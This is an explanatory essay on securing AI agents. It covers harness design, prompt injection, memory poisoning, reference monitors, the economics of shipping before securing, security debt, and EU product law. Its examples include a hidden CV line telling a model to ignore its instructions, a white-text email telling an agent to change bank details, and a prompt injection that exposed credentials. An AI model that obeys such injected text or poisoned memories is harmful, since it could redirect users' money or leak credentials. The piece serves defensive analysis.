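# AI agents built for capability before security, and what that costs later

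## What an AI agent is made of and where its protection can sit

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions through tools to complete a task. Besides answering questions as a chatbot does, an agent can read a mailbox, browse the web, run code and keep notes for later use. Agents spread quickly in 2025 and 2026, while researchers were still arguing over how to secure them. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on its user's computer, came out in November 2025. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had more than 360,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub by May 2026, and over 100 entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

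The parts of an agent can be seen in a routine office job, such as when a small firm asks its agent to deal with a supplier's invoice. The agent reads the supplier's email, looks up the supplier in the firm's accounts and drafts a bank payment.

### The parts, followed through one payment

By itself, the model only reads and produces text. Ordinary software around it supplies that text, runs its tool calls and stores its state. Engineers call this software the harness, and Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, define an agent as a model plus a harness. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), makes the same distinction: Claude Code is the harness, and Claude is the model inside it. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call,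 where state is stored and when a run may stop. At each of these points, ordinary code could block something, whatever text the model has produced.

The payment example follows the steps of an agent run that Pirch and colleagues describe. The harness builds the first prompt from the agent's standing instructions, any relevant memories, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model replies with a structured request to open the supplier's email. The harness parses the reply, runs the mail tool, adds the email's text to a list of messages and sends the whole list back to the model. The model then requests the supplier's record, followed by a payment draft, and the harness adds each result to the list. The run ends when the model signals that it has finished or when the harness reaches its step limit.

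A tool here is a program with defined inputs, such as "search mail" or "create payment draft". Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Agents can also load skills, which are written descriptions of how to do a job. A skill guides the model but doesn't determine exactly what it does, and Pirch and colleagues point out that the same skill can lead to different tool calls on different occasions. Credentials are the passwords, keys and access tokens that let the tools into the mailbox, the accounts and the bank. Anyone who steers the tool calls can use those credentials without seeing them.

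A working agent doesn't need much code. Barbaste and colleagues read the source of eleven harnesses, most of them for coding agents, as they stood in July 2026. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has roughly 100 lines and a single tool, the command line. Its developers report scores on a standard coding benchmark in the same range as those of systems a thousand times its size. The comparison is loose because the scores come from different models and dates, but it suggests that the extra code in the big systems goes largely into safety, error recovery, cost control and ways to add features. An agent can do its job without a protective layer, which is one reason developers can leave that layer until later.

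### Instructions and data in one stream

When the model drafts the payment, its input contains the firm's instructions, the user's request, the supplier's email and the accounts record. The model processes all of it as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that a model has no separate internal categories for "instruction" and "data". It only predicts the next token from the text so far.

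His example is a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate adds a hidden line telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application, and the model may well comply. This is prompt injection, in which an agent reads text that the model treats as an instruction, against the user's wishes. In the payment task, the supplier's email could include a line in white type telling the agent to replace the bank details on file before paying.

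Databases once had a problem that looks similar. An attacker could type a database command into a web form and the database would run it. Programmers can now prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately so that the database never runs the input as a command. David C doubts that models will ever have an equivalent. Developers can mark which passages are data, or train a model to prioritise its real instructions, but these measures only lower the odds of a successful attack and don't enforce a boundary between instructions and data.

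An attacker can also supply false data without any instruction. For example, an invoice might simply show the wrong account number, and even a perfect detector of hidden instructions would not flag it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate route, malicious data injection, and gives attacker-supplied financial values as an example.

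### What an agent remembers

Everything described so far happens within one session. Persistent memory is information an agent saves in one session and reads in later ones, and it comes in several forms.

Text files are the simplest form of memory. In Claude Code, as Anthropic documented it in November 2026, users write one set of files and the model writes another, from corrections and preferences it has picked up. Both load at the start of every session. In a vector store, software turns each note into a list of numbers, so that notes with similar meanings have similar numbers, and fetches those closest to the task at hand. It can find a note that shares no words with the question. A graph stores things and the relations between them, such as a supplier, an account and the link "is paid through". Summaries condense long conversations or many notes into a few lines. A derived memory is a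 summary, rule or skill that the agent has produced from earlier memories or conversations, and derived memories cause much of the trouble later on. Some research systems keep memory as numerical state inside the model, where people can't simply read an entry and correct it.

Products mix these forms. None of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined used vector search as its main memory store; most relied on plain files. The OpenClaw documentation of September 2026 describes start-up files, daily notes, a search that combines vectors with keywords, and a background job named "dreaming" that distils the daily notes into long-term memory. Products also differ in who checks new memories. In OpenAI's Codex, a background agent extracts and merges memories by itself. In Google's Gemini CLI, an extraction agent leaves its proposals in an inbox until the user applies them, although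 the main model can also edit the memory files directly.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a memory into six phases: write, store, retrieve, execute (act on it), share, and forget. Suppose the agent reads the supplier's email and writes a note that this supplier now uses account B. The harness stores the note, and a later summary merges it into a general description of how the firm pays its suppliers. Three weeks later, another invoice arrives, the search retrieves the note, and the agent acts on it by drafting a payment to account B. It may also have shared the note with a second agent that handles tax. Eventually somebody notices the mistake and tells the agent to forget the note.

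If a fraudster wrote that email, the firm has suffered memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets false or hostile content saved in an agent's persistent memory, where it influences later sessions. Experimenters have done this through several channels, including web pages the agent merely visits. The delay makes the attack hard to catch, because a monitor that checks one session at a time records only an agent taking a note and, weeks later, an agent consulting its notes. Summaries make the problem worse. Lin and colleagues observe that even a legitimate summariser can turn a tentative claim into an apparent fact, and that a poisoned entry gains authority once the agent has distilled it into a general lesson.

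A note in the agent's memory, such as "never pay a new account without telephoning first", is not a reliable safeguard, because it is just more text in the stream and later text can outweigh it. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's memory files are context rather than "enforced configuration", and the OpenClaw developers warn that memory "does not enforce policy".

### Four ideas from computer security

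Enforcement has to come from somewhere else. Computer security describes where with the term "trusted computing base", which means the set of parts that must work correctly for a system's security to hold. On a phone, it includes the operating system but not a downloaded game. Many manufacturers protect the operating system with hardware that verifies the software at start-up.

A reference monitor checks every requested action against a policy and can refuse it. For an agent, the monitor sits outside the model. Similarly, when a phone app requests access to the camera, the operating system grants or refuses it, and the app cannot bypass that decision. The monitor must check every action because an attacker needs only one unchecked path.

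Least privilege means giving a component only the access its task needs. Android, for instance, keeps an app out of other apps' files. Information flow control means labelling data by origin or sensitivity and restricting where labelled data may go. Browsers do a modest version of this with cookies, recording which site set each one and returning it only to that site. OpenClaw's dreaming job has a similar rule that keeps notes from untrusted sources out of long-term memory.

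*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, Nvidia, three American universities and other organisations, places the model outside the trusted computing base. Operating systems are designed on the assumption that any program might be hostile, and the paper argues that a harness should treat its model the same way. Pirch and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing the model to an untrusted user and the harness to the operating system's core. They add that the analogy fails in many current products. In many OpenClaw-style agents, the model's decisions, the tools, the memory and the file access all share one zone of trust, so the harness is not isolated from the model.

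### Two designs for the same payment

In one design, the agent has standing access to the mailbox, the accounts and the bank, and perhaps a command line, while the model has a written instruction to beware of suspicious invoices. OpenClaw's default settings were close to this in May 2026. On a single-user installation, the agent could run commands on the host computer without asking. OpenClaw's developers call this default "intentional UX", a deliberate choice about user experience. In their security guide, they acknowledge that no setup is perfectly secure, advise starting with the smallest access that works, and supply a stricter configuration that blocks commands altogether.

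This design lets the agent easily handle work that nobody planned for. If the invoice arrives in an odd file format, the agent writes a short script to open it. But the design prevents only the harmful actions that the model recognises and declines to take. Those can be a large share, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* concedes that defences inside the model can substantially reduce successful attacks, while outside controls take engineering effort and make the agent slower and less useful. When the model fails, the damage can extend to everything the agent's credentials can reach.

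The other design splits the job. The model that reads the email has no payment tool and can pass on only an invoice number and an amount. The account number comes from the firm's own record. A reference monitor blocks any draft that names a different account or exceeds a set sum. David C recommends a similar, simple rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that a model's privileges drop to those of a party while it processes information from that party. A stranger may not pay money out of the firm's account, so a model reading a stranger's email may not either. CaMeL, a research system, applies the idea more generally. A model writes a plan, and an interpreter runs it while enforcing a policy.

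Under the split design, the money cannot go to the new account even if the hidden line about new bank details fools the model completely. The same check stops the invoice with a plain wrong number. But the design is rigid, so when the supplier really does change banks, the agent stops and a person has to update the record. Somebody also has to write the rules, and turning a user's loose wishes into exact rules is an unsolved research problem. The monitor will still pass a fake invoice for a plausible sum in the name of a genuine supplier. It is also only as good as the record it consults. If the agent is allowed to edit that record, or if the record is the agent's own memory, an attacker can change the record so that a fraudulent payment passes the check.

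Kim and colleagues describe the choice as a general trade-off between flexibility and security, along seven dimensions that include memory, tools and access to sensitive data. Products make this trade-off differently. In July 2026, Codex combined written rules, a second model that reviews risky commands, and a sandbox, which is a closed-off environment for running code. Claude Code offered an optional sandbox. Barbaste and colleagues found no built-in sandbox in five of the eleven systems. They count OpenClaw among the five, although its documentation lists sandbox settings that users can switch on. The developers of Pi, another of the five, deliberately left out a sandbox, arguing that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary".

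Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (April 2026) describes a move from the first design towards the second. The company's hosted agents at first ran model-written code in the same container as the credentials. A prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment, and an attacker who obtained the tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions. The engineers considered issuing tokens with narrower powers, but judged that this would rely on a guess about what a model cannot do with a limited token, and models keep improving. They moved the credentials out of the sandbox's reach instead. For outside services, a separate proxy now fetches the credentials from a vault and makes the call.

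### Three claims to test

Critics of the way agents reached the market make three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The first claim is that developers built AI agents for capability before security. David C compares this to attacks on databases through web forms, which were first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010. By then, many websites depended on the technology and few had protected themselves. Better defaults took about a decade of breaches to arrive, and he fears the same will happen with agents. The comparison makes the claim plausible, but it doesn't show what today's vendors knew or whether waiting would have been wiser.

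Pirch and colleagues also hold that adding security to an agent already designed and in use costs more than building it in. They call such retrofitting "difficult and error-prone", and give this as the reason some developers wrap a finished agent in a secure container rather than alter it. This is an informed judgement, not based on any measurement of cost. Anthropic's redesign is partly evidence against it, because separating the harness from the container also cut the median wait for a first response by roughly 60%. The engineers give no figure for the labour the redesign took.

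The last claim is that a corrupted memory is hard to clean up. Deleting the false note about account B removes only one entry. Lin and colleagues explain that copies of the note and memories derived from it may survive in conversation logs, summaries, search indexes, lessons the agent has drawn, and stores it shares with other agents. Wiping everything would remove them, but also everything legitimate the agent had learned about the firm. The hard goal is selective repair, which means removing the poisoned memories while keeping every legitimate one that is needed. This requires knowing which memories came from the bad email, so the harness must have kept a record of each memory's origin, or provenance, from the day it was written.

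## Why vendors ship first, and what postponed security work costs

A company that launches an agent with weak protection isn't necessarily careless. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), Ross Anderson argued that perverse incentives cause at least as much insecurity as poor technology does, and that it is often rational to sell a product first and secure it later. Anderson was a security engineer at the University of Cambridge, and his examples were Windows, cash machines and credit cards. He discussed the race for customers, the need to attract developers, what buyers can't see, and who bears the losses when something goes wrong. Some of these points apply to AI agents better than others.

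### The race for customers

Many information products become more valuable as more people use them, as telephones and credit cards did, which economists call a network effect. Software also costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, so competition on price alone would push a vendor's revenue towards zero. Vendors can avoid this if switching costs keep their customers from leaving, because a firm that has built its files and habits around one product loses money by moving to another. In such markets one company tends to end up with most of the customers, and a rival that spends an extra year on security may be too late to win them. Anderson summed up the resulting attitude as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", and thought it perfectly rational in many markets.

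Agents share some of these features. As an agent gains users, more people write skills and connectors for it, which attract more users. OpenClaw received its GitHub stars in about six months, although starring a project is free and doesn't show that anyone runs it. The point about copying costs fits less well, because a harness is free to copy but somebody has to pay for the computing time each task uses.

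Switching costs for agents could turn out to be high or low. An agent that has spent a year learning how a firm pays its suppliers is hard to replace, so persistent memory may discourage customers from switching. Yet most of the harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined keep that memory in plain files, which a user can copy into a competing product, and MCP lets the same tools work with many agents. So far, lock-in looks weaker than it was for Windows, but vendors may still race to ship because they expect lock-in to grow.

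Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI vendor Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the AI industry needed to give safety measures time to catch up, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Give Safety Measures* (2026). He was concerned about far larger dangers than a diverted invoice, including a swarm of agents that takes over the internet. But his appeal to the whole industry makes sense if a company that slows down alone loses its customers to competitors.

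### Courting developers

A platform is worth little without programs that run on it, so its vendor has to please the people who write them. Anderson argued that mandatory security lowers a platform's value because it makes developers' work harder. Windows 95 and 98 shipped with little protection. Windows NT had access controls, but most applications ran with administrator privileges, which made the controls largely irrelevant. In *Security Economics* (2012), Anderson attributed this weak protection to Microsoft's races against the Mac and OS/2, not to careless engineers. Anderson and Moore write in *Information Security Economics* that the winner of such a race tends to add security later, but designs it to lock customers in as well.

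The argument that vendors leave out security to make developers' work easier applies especially well to agents. OpenClaw's permissive defaults let skill authors assume their skills can use the command line. The first version of MCP, released in November 2024, left out authentication, which made connectors quicker to write. Claude Code's sandbox is optional.

Codex and Pi are exceptions. Codex has a sandbox, even though OpenAI was competing hard for the same programmers. Pi's developers left one out because they feared it would create false confidence, not for convenience. Vendors' documents show that they cared about friction, and OpenClaw's phrase "intentional UX" is close to an open admission that it traded security for convenience. But the documents don't show any vendor rejecting a particular protection for fear of losing developers.

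### What buyers cannot see

Suppose a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who thinks the odds are even will offer $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only lemons stay on the market, and once buyers notice, the price falls to $1,000. Anderson applied this idea, which came from the economist George Akerlof, to security. Buyers who can't tell a secure product from an insecure one won't pay extra for security, so a vendor can't recover what it spends on it.

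Anderson and Moore add that sometimes even the vendor doesn't know how secure its software is. Amodei gave an example in a November 2026 essay quoted in Birchtree's *AI thinks different*. Anthropic had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own internal systems, and he called this representative of what AI was finding across the industry. The count doesn't measure how serious the issues were, but a company that discovers 18,000 of them can't have had a good idea beforehand of how secure it was.

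Buyers can find out something about an agent's security. Documentation usually mentions a sandbox if there is one, and anyone with the skill can read the code of an open-source harness. A small firm that wants its invoices handled will check neither. It most needs to know how the agent behaves when a capable attacker targets it, but it can't learn that from a month's trial, because a badly protected agent works just as smoothly as a well-protected one until somebody attacks.

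Independent testing could help, depending on who pays for it. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, vendors pay the evaluators, and Anderson observed that this encourages vendors to shop around for the most lenient one. He preferred the older American "Orange Book" scheme in one respect, because the government evaluated products that it would itself rely on.

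### Who pays for a failure

In the United States, when a customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the burden of proof was on the customer, and meeting it was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks had much less fraud because they spent their security money more effectively, even though they spent less. Anderson concluded more generally that problems are likely when the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers when protection fails.

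The losses can be far larger than the attackers' gains. Rustock, a network of hijacked computers, sent about a third of the world's spam in 2010. In his 2012 paper, Anderson estimated that Rustock earned its operators $3.5 million, while fighting spam cost about $1 billion worldwide. He concluded that each dollar the operators earned cost everyone else $100.

If an agent sends a firm's payment to the wrong account, the firm loses the money. The agent's vendor may lose a customer, and the company that made the underlying model may never hear of it. *2026 call to arms* (2026), a Cambridge paper on software engineering, describes the same division in software generally, where the risks fall largely on end users and society. It adds that organisations often choose not to pay for lower risk even when they have the option.

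Vendors do carry some of the risk when they host an agent themselves. Anthropic moved credentials out of its hosted agents' containers, as Anderson's argument would predict for a company that bears some of the risk, though one case isn't enough to establish the motive.

### Other reasons to launch early

One more charitable explanation for the same launches is that nobody knew how to build a secure agent. When OpenAI released Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025, its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, wrote that prompt injection remained an unsolved security problem. The company knew about the weakness but could not have said how long a solution would take, and David C doubts that a complete one will ever arrive.

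That is a weaker excuse than it seems, because reference monitors and least privilege both date from the 1970s. A vendor that couldn't solve prompt injection could still have limited the damage from a hidden instruction by keeping bank credentials out of the model's reach.

Such limits have drawbacks, however. An agent without access to a user's email can't handle the invoices that arrive there, and one that asks before every command may train its user to click "yes" automatically. Anderson treated security mainly as a burden on developers, but dangerous access is much of what customers are buying in an agent, and they may still want it even if they fully understand the danger.

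Vendors can also learn from deployment which attacks matter, and Anderson himself gives this view some support. In 2012 he recalled that security researchers on the early internet had no real attacks to study, so they imagined an opponent who could intercept and modify every message. Defending everything against that opponent costs too much. Once criminals had moved online, researchers could measure what they did and defend against that. A vendor that tries to secure an agent before launch must make similar guesses. But a vendor that learns from deployment learns only from attacks that somebody notices, and an agent's poisoned memory can go unnoticed for weeks. The vendor could also learn something from a small trial with limited access, at lower risk to everyone else.

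If vendors lacked only knowledge, they should adopt a protection soon after somebody shows that it works. If Anderson is right about the incentives, many will still wait until customers or the law make delay expensive.

### Technical debt and security debt

Programmers have long compared postponed work to debt. Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison in a 1992 report on WyCash, a program for managing investment portfolios, and used it to defend early release as much as to warn about it. He wrote that shipping first-time code is like borrowing. It speeds up development and does little harm if the team soon repays the loan by rewriting the code with what it has learned. If the team doesn't, all the time it later spends on the not-quite-right code counts as interest.

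Sculley, Holt and colleagues, then at Google, extended the idea to machine learning in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). The machine-learning code is a small part of such a system, and much more code around it collects data, handles configuration and monitors results. The parts are hard to separate because a change to one input can alter how the model uses all the others. They called this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". They also warned of "undeclared consumers", other systems that come to depend on a model's output without its owners' knowledge. An agent's memory can acquire undeclared consumers too, for instance when a second agent begins to rely on a note the first one wrote.

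Security debt is the security work that a vendor postpones at launch, plus the extra cost that builds up until somebody does it. Unlike a borrower, who knows the balance and pays interest on a schedule, a vendor may not know which protections are missing, and the debt may cause no losses for two years and then heavy losses in one afternoon. Much of the loss also falls on people who never agreed to postpone the work.

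### Do late fixes cost more?

Many engineers believe that postponed fixes quickly become more expensive. The belief goes back largely to Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981), which drew on large projects of the 1970s at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs. Boehm found that the cost of fixing an error in a large project rises about a hundredfold if it goes uncorrected for long enough, and rises less in small projects. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* (2023) cites a later summary by Boehm and Victor Basili, in which a fix after delivery often costs about 100 times as much as one during requirements and design, or about 5 times as much for small, non-critical systems. An error that could have been fixed by changing one sentence in a specification may later require changes to hundreds of lines of code, along with the tests and manuals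 that go with them.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) looked for evidence that issues become harder to resolve the longer they are left. Nearly every citation led back to Boehm's book or related works. They found nine sources based on real projects, but the underlying data for many of these was no longer available. A 2004 report on NASA projects cites nine "studies" of rising costs, but only Boehm's uses real project data, and several of the others are fictitious examples.

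They then tested the claim on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, using a database with 47,376 defect logs. Developers had recorded when each defect entered the product, when they removed it, and how many minutes they worked, excluding interruptions. To compare phases, the researchers divided the total time spent on a removal activity, such as a review or a round of testing, by the number of defects it removed. The time per defect therefore includes finding the problem and checking the repair.

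The increases were small. The median time to resolve a requirements error was 13 minutes at the requirements review, 10 in unit testing (tests of single components), 33 in integration testing and 24 in system testing. For coding errors, it rose from 10 minutes at code review to 16 in acceptance testing. The only statistically significant rise was for errors from the planning phase, which took 8 minutes at the requirements review and 24 in unit testing, a factor of three.

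This is good evidence against a universal law of hundredfold growth, but weaker evidence about agents already in use. The records stop before delivery, so they include no repairs to a product customers depended on. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older studies reported steep growth well before delivery, so some of it should have appeared in their own data. The projects were also small, with a median of six people and 61 days. All used the Team Software Process, a method built around early reviews and developed by the employer of two of the researchers. About a quarter of the fixes were simple changes to documentation, and the analysis didn't separate severe defects from trivial ones.

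There is less disagreement about architecture. Menzies and colleagues accept that early decisions about a system's structure may be too expensive to reverse, and cite a million-line missile defence system in which design changes took about twice the effort of changes to the code and tests. *Mitigating Risks in Software Development through Effective Requirements Engineering* predicts that the cost of fixing an error rises most steeply once the error is embedded in architecture, contracts or deployed data, but presents this as a judgement, not a measured result. A missing check in an agent's mail tool resembles the small defects in the 171 projects, whereas keeping the model, the credentials and the memory in one zone of trust is an architectural decision, and memories saved without provenance are deployed data. A large increase in the cost of fixing those last two is plausible, but neither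 study measured one.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The vendor's choice can be written as a simple inequality. Let G be the vendor's gain from launching early, R0 the cost of securing the agent before launch, and Rt the cost of securing it later. L is the added loss expected from attacks in the meantime, and s is the share of that loss that the vendor bears. A vendor that waits pays R0. A vendor that ships early gains G but pays Rt and sL. It ships early if

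G > (Rt − R0) + sL

All the numbers below are invented, and the unit could be millions of euros. In the starting case, G = 30, R0 = 10, Rt = 25, L = 40 and s = 0.2. Each later row changes only the values it lists.

| Invented case | G | (Rt − R0) + sL | Vendor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30 | 15 + 8 = 23 | Ship early |
| Vendor bears the whole loss (s = 1) | 30 | 15 + 40 = 55 | Wait |
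| Later repair is cheap (Rt = 12) | 30 | 2 + 8 = 10 | Ship early |
| Securing first is very hard (R0 = 40) and s = 1 | 30 | −15 + 40 = 25 | Ship early |

In the starting case, the vendor makes a net gain of 7 by shipping early, while everyone else loses 32. The vendor would prefer to wait if it had to bear more than 37.5% of the loss.

An early launch may be good for society even when the vendor bears only part of the loss, because customers get a useful agent sooner. The inequality leaves out that benefit, which would outweigh the net loss in the starting case if it were worth more than 25. But part of G may come from customers taken from a rival, which benefits only the vendor.

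In the last row, nobody yet knows how to secure an agent properly. Even a vendor that pays for every loss ships early in this case, because it expects securing agents to become easier. An early launch therefore doesn't prove that the vendor was pushing risk onto others.

A low s also gives the vendor less reason to do the postponed security work. Suppose the expected loss is 40 if the vendor secures the agent later and 100 if it never does. A vendor that bears a fifth of the loss (s = 0.2) would pay 20 if it never secured the agent, which is less than the 33 it would pay to secure it later (25 for the work and 8 for losses in the meantime). With s = 1, never securing the agent would cost the vendor 100 and securing it later would cost 65, so the vendor does the work.

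Actual figures for the cost of postponed security work are hard to find. Surveys provide some estimates of losses, but how vendors and customers share those losses depends mostly on contracts and law.

### Liability and product-security law

Making vendors pay for harm raises s directly. Anderson and Moore note that legal theorists have long held that liability belongs with the party best able to manage the risk. With an agent, it isn't obvious who that is, because the model, the harness and the malicious skill may come from three different suppliers, and the user may have switched off the sandbox.

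Software risks are also hard to insure. Insurers dislike losses that occur together, and one flaw can hurt the many firms that run the same program. Anderson and Moore doubt that Microsoft could have bought insurance if the law had made it liable for software risks. AI agents may pose the same problem, because thousands may run on the same model and an attack that works on one may work on many.

The European Union mainly regulates the product. Its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network. Manufacturers must assess the risks, ship a secure default configuration, release no product with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and fix flaws during a support period that normally lasts at least five years. Under the Act's timetable, they have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11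 September 2026, with a first warning within 24 hours. The main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Fines for breaking the central requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

An agent that a company sells for installation on a customer's computer should fall within the Act, along with any online processing it needs to work. A purely web-based service generally does not. Free software that nobody supplies commercially is also outside the main duties, although organisations that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter ones. A popular open-source agent could therefore fall outside most of the law, even though a company that builds a paid product on it would be covered.

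The Act mostly affects G in the inequality, because a vendor can't lawfully sell the product before doing the required work. But for most products the manufacturer assesses its own compliance, which invites the kind of leniency Anderson saw in evaluators paid by the vendor. The Act doesn't mention prompt injection, though its definition of a vulnerability seems broad enough to include it. If it does, any current agent would find it hard to meet a strict reading of "no known exploitable vulnerabilities".

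Compensation comes under a separate law, the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can be liable for harm caused by a missing security update. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, property damage, or loss of data they don't use professionally. A firm whose agent paid a fraudster would get nothing under this law, so the contract still determines s for that kind of loss.

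### Cheaper repair through AI

AI may be changing how much human effort security work takes. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how, in October 2026, a team from Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs unusual inputs to make them crash. A formal proof covers every input within its stated limits, whereas an ordinary test tries only some. In some cases Claude had to patch bugs before the property it was proving held. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). By comparison, human experts needed about 20 person-years to verify the core of one small operating system, seL4.

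Google DeepMind has done something similar for the encryption code in the messaging app Signal. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that DeepMind's agents wrote more than six million lines of proof and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to review.

Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that a proof needs an exact statement of what the software should do, and that somebody has to write it. An experiment described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives some idea of how much this matters. Researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code of programs with 21 known logic bugs, in which the software breaks a rule it should follow. When the model had to work out the rule itself, its best method found 11 of the bugs, and the same method found 20 when the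 researchers supplied the rule. Even the lower score may overstate the model's ability, since in a separate check recent models recalled most of the bugs disclosed before 2025.

Some rules for an agent are easy to state precisely, such as "No payment draft may name an account that isn't in the firm's record." AI could help prove that a harness enforces that rule, but "Do what the user would want" is too vague for such a proof. Proving that the mail tool can't crash also wouldn't stop the model from obeying an instruction hidden in an email.

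Repair also lags far behind discovery. Project Glasswing gives security researchers access to Anthropic's strongest models. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), the project had produced 37,966 findings by 2 November. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 5,276 confirmed, distinct vulnerabilities in its public register, of which 217 had a public fix. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) gives Anthropic's count from the end of November, 629 patched out of 5,087. By either count, at least 87% remained open. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program cURL, received 45 reports and found that 19 of the first 34 he analysed weren't vulnerabilities.

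By contrast, Anthropic fixed 18,000 issues in its own systems. A company with its own staff and full control of the code can repair it quickly, while a volunteer has to judge many reports from strangers. An agent vendor is somewhere in between, because it controls the harness but has to wait for other people to fix their skills and connectors.

In 2001, Anderson gave a statistical argument against relying on fixing bugs one at a time. In his example, a product has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000 (Anderson's text has 100,000, which doesn't match his other figures). That is only 1% of the bugs, so the defender has almost certainly missed the one the attacker found. Anderson thought a defender might do better by making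 a single change that removes many bugs, or by making the security-critical part of the system small enough to check thoroughly.

Anthropic has tried this kind of approach with AI. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes a search through 25 projects for code that was unnecessarily exposed to outsiders. In OpenSSH, a standard program for remote access, people who hadn't logged in could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code. The maintainers blocked these users from reaching about 20% of the code, which also protects against any undiscovered bugs in it.

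Attackers have these tools too. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that from January 2027 Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them, down from 90, because other people's models are increasingly likely to find the same flaws. This raises L in the inequality for any vendor that postpones security work. Cheaper repair lowers Rt, which by itself makes shipping first more attractive, as the third row of the table shows. But if AI also cuts the time needed to secure an agent before launch from six months to a week, G shrinks because the vendor gives up much less by waiting. *2026 call to arms* is pessimistic about the outcome for software in general, because cheaper coding will also produce ever larger codebases that need securing.

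## Why protection is hard to add to a finished agent

Making repairs easier helps less when a weakness comes from how an agent's parts fit together, because fixing it may mean changing the design. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes what a secure design would need and the obstacles to building one.

### Enforcing policy where the agent acts

Because the paper treats the model as untrusted, it recommends that developers enforce security at the "action boundary", the points where an agent opens files, runs commands, uses the network or writes to its memory. A user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads can make it more permissive. The reference monitor at this boundary blocks a forbidden action whether an attacker fooled the model, the model made a mistake, or it was pursuing some goal of its own.

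This makes security depend more on the parts outside the model. The operating system, sandbox, policy and monitor all belong to the trusted computing base, and the model may attack any of them. The paper therefore recommends keeping these parts small and purpose-built.

As evidence, the paper examines eleven attacks on real products, including Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT, Cursor and Claude Code, and sorts them by the security principles they violated.

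| Principle | What went wrong | Attacks (of 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Data or instructions crossed between trusted and untrusted places | 11 |
| Least privilege | The agent had access that its task didn't need | 6 |
| Complete mediation | Some input or action escaped the checks | 3 |
| Tamper resistance | Outside text changed memory or settings that the agent trusted | 2 |
| Allowance for human error | Safety depended on a person's vigilance, or the agent fell for a trick meant for people | 2 |

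Every attack broke at least two principles. For example, the paper counts SpAIware, an attack on ChatGPT's memory, as a violation of both tamper resistance and information flow. The case descriptions also mention three violations missing from the paper's summary table, so the smaller counts are approximate.

These figures don't measure how common each weakness is. Ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of one security researcher, Johann Rehberger, who also co-wrote a longer companion paper, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025). Information flow is also such a broad principle that almost any successful prompt injection would violate it. The six failures of least privilege are more informative, because a developer can take away unneeded access without solving prompt injection. According to the paper, its proposed mechanisms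 should stop a large share of such attacks, but it doesn't include an implementation or a rerun of the eleven attacks.

### Instructions and data in the same stream

The most familiar obstacle is that the model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. Useful agents constantly have to follow instructions found in data, so a developer can't forbid this. For example, an agent that connects to an unfamiliar service has to follow instructions in documentation written by a stranger.

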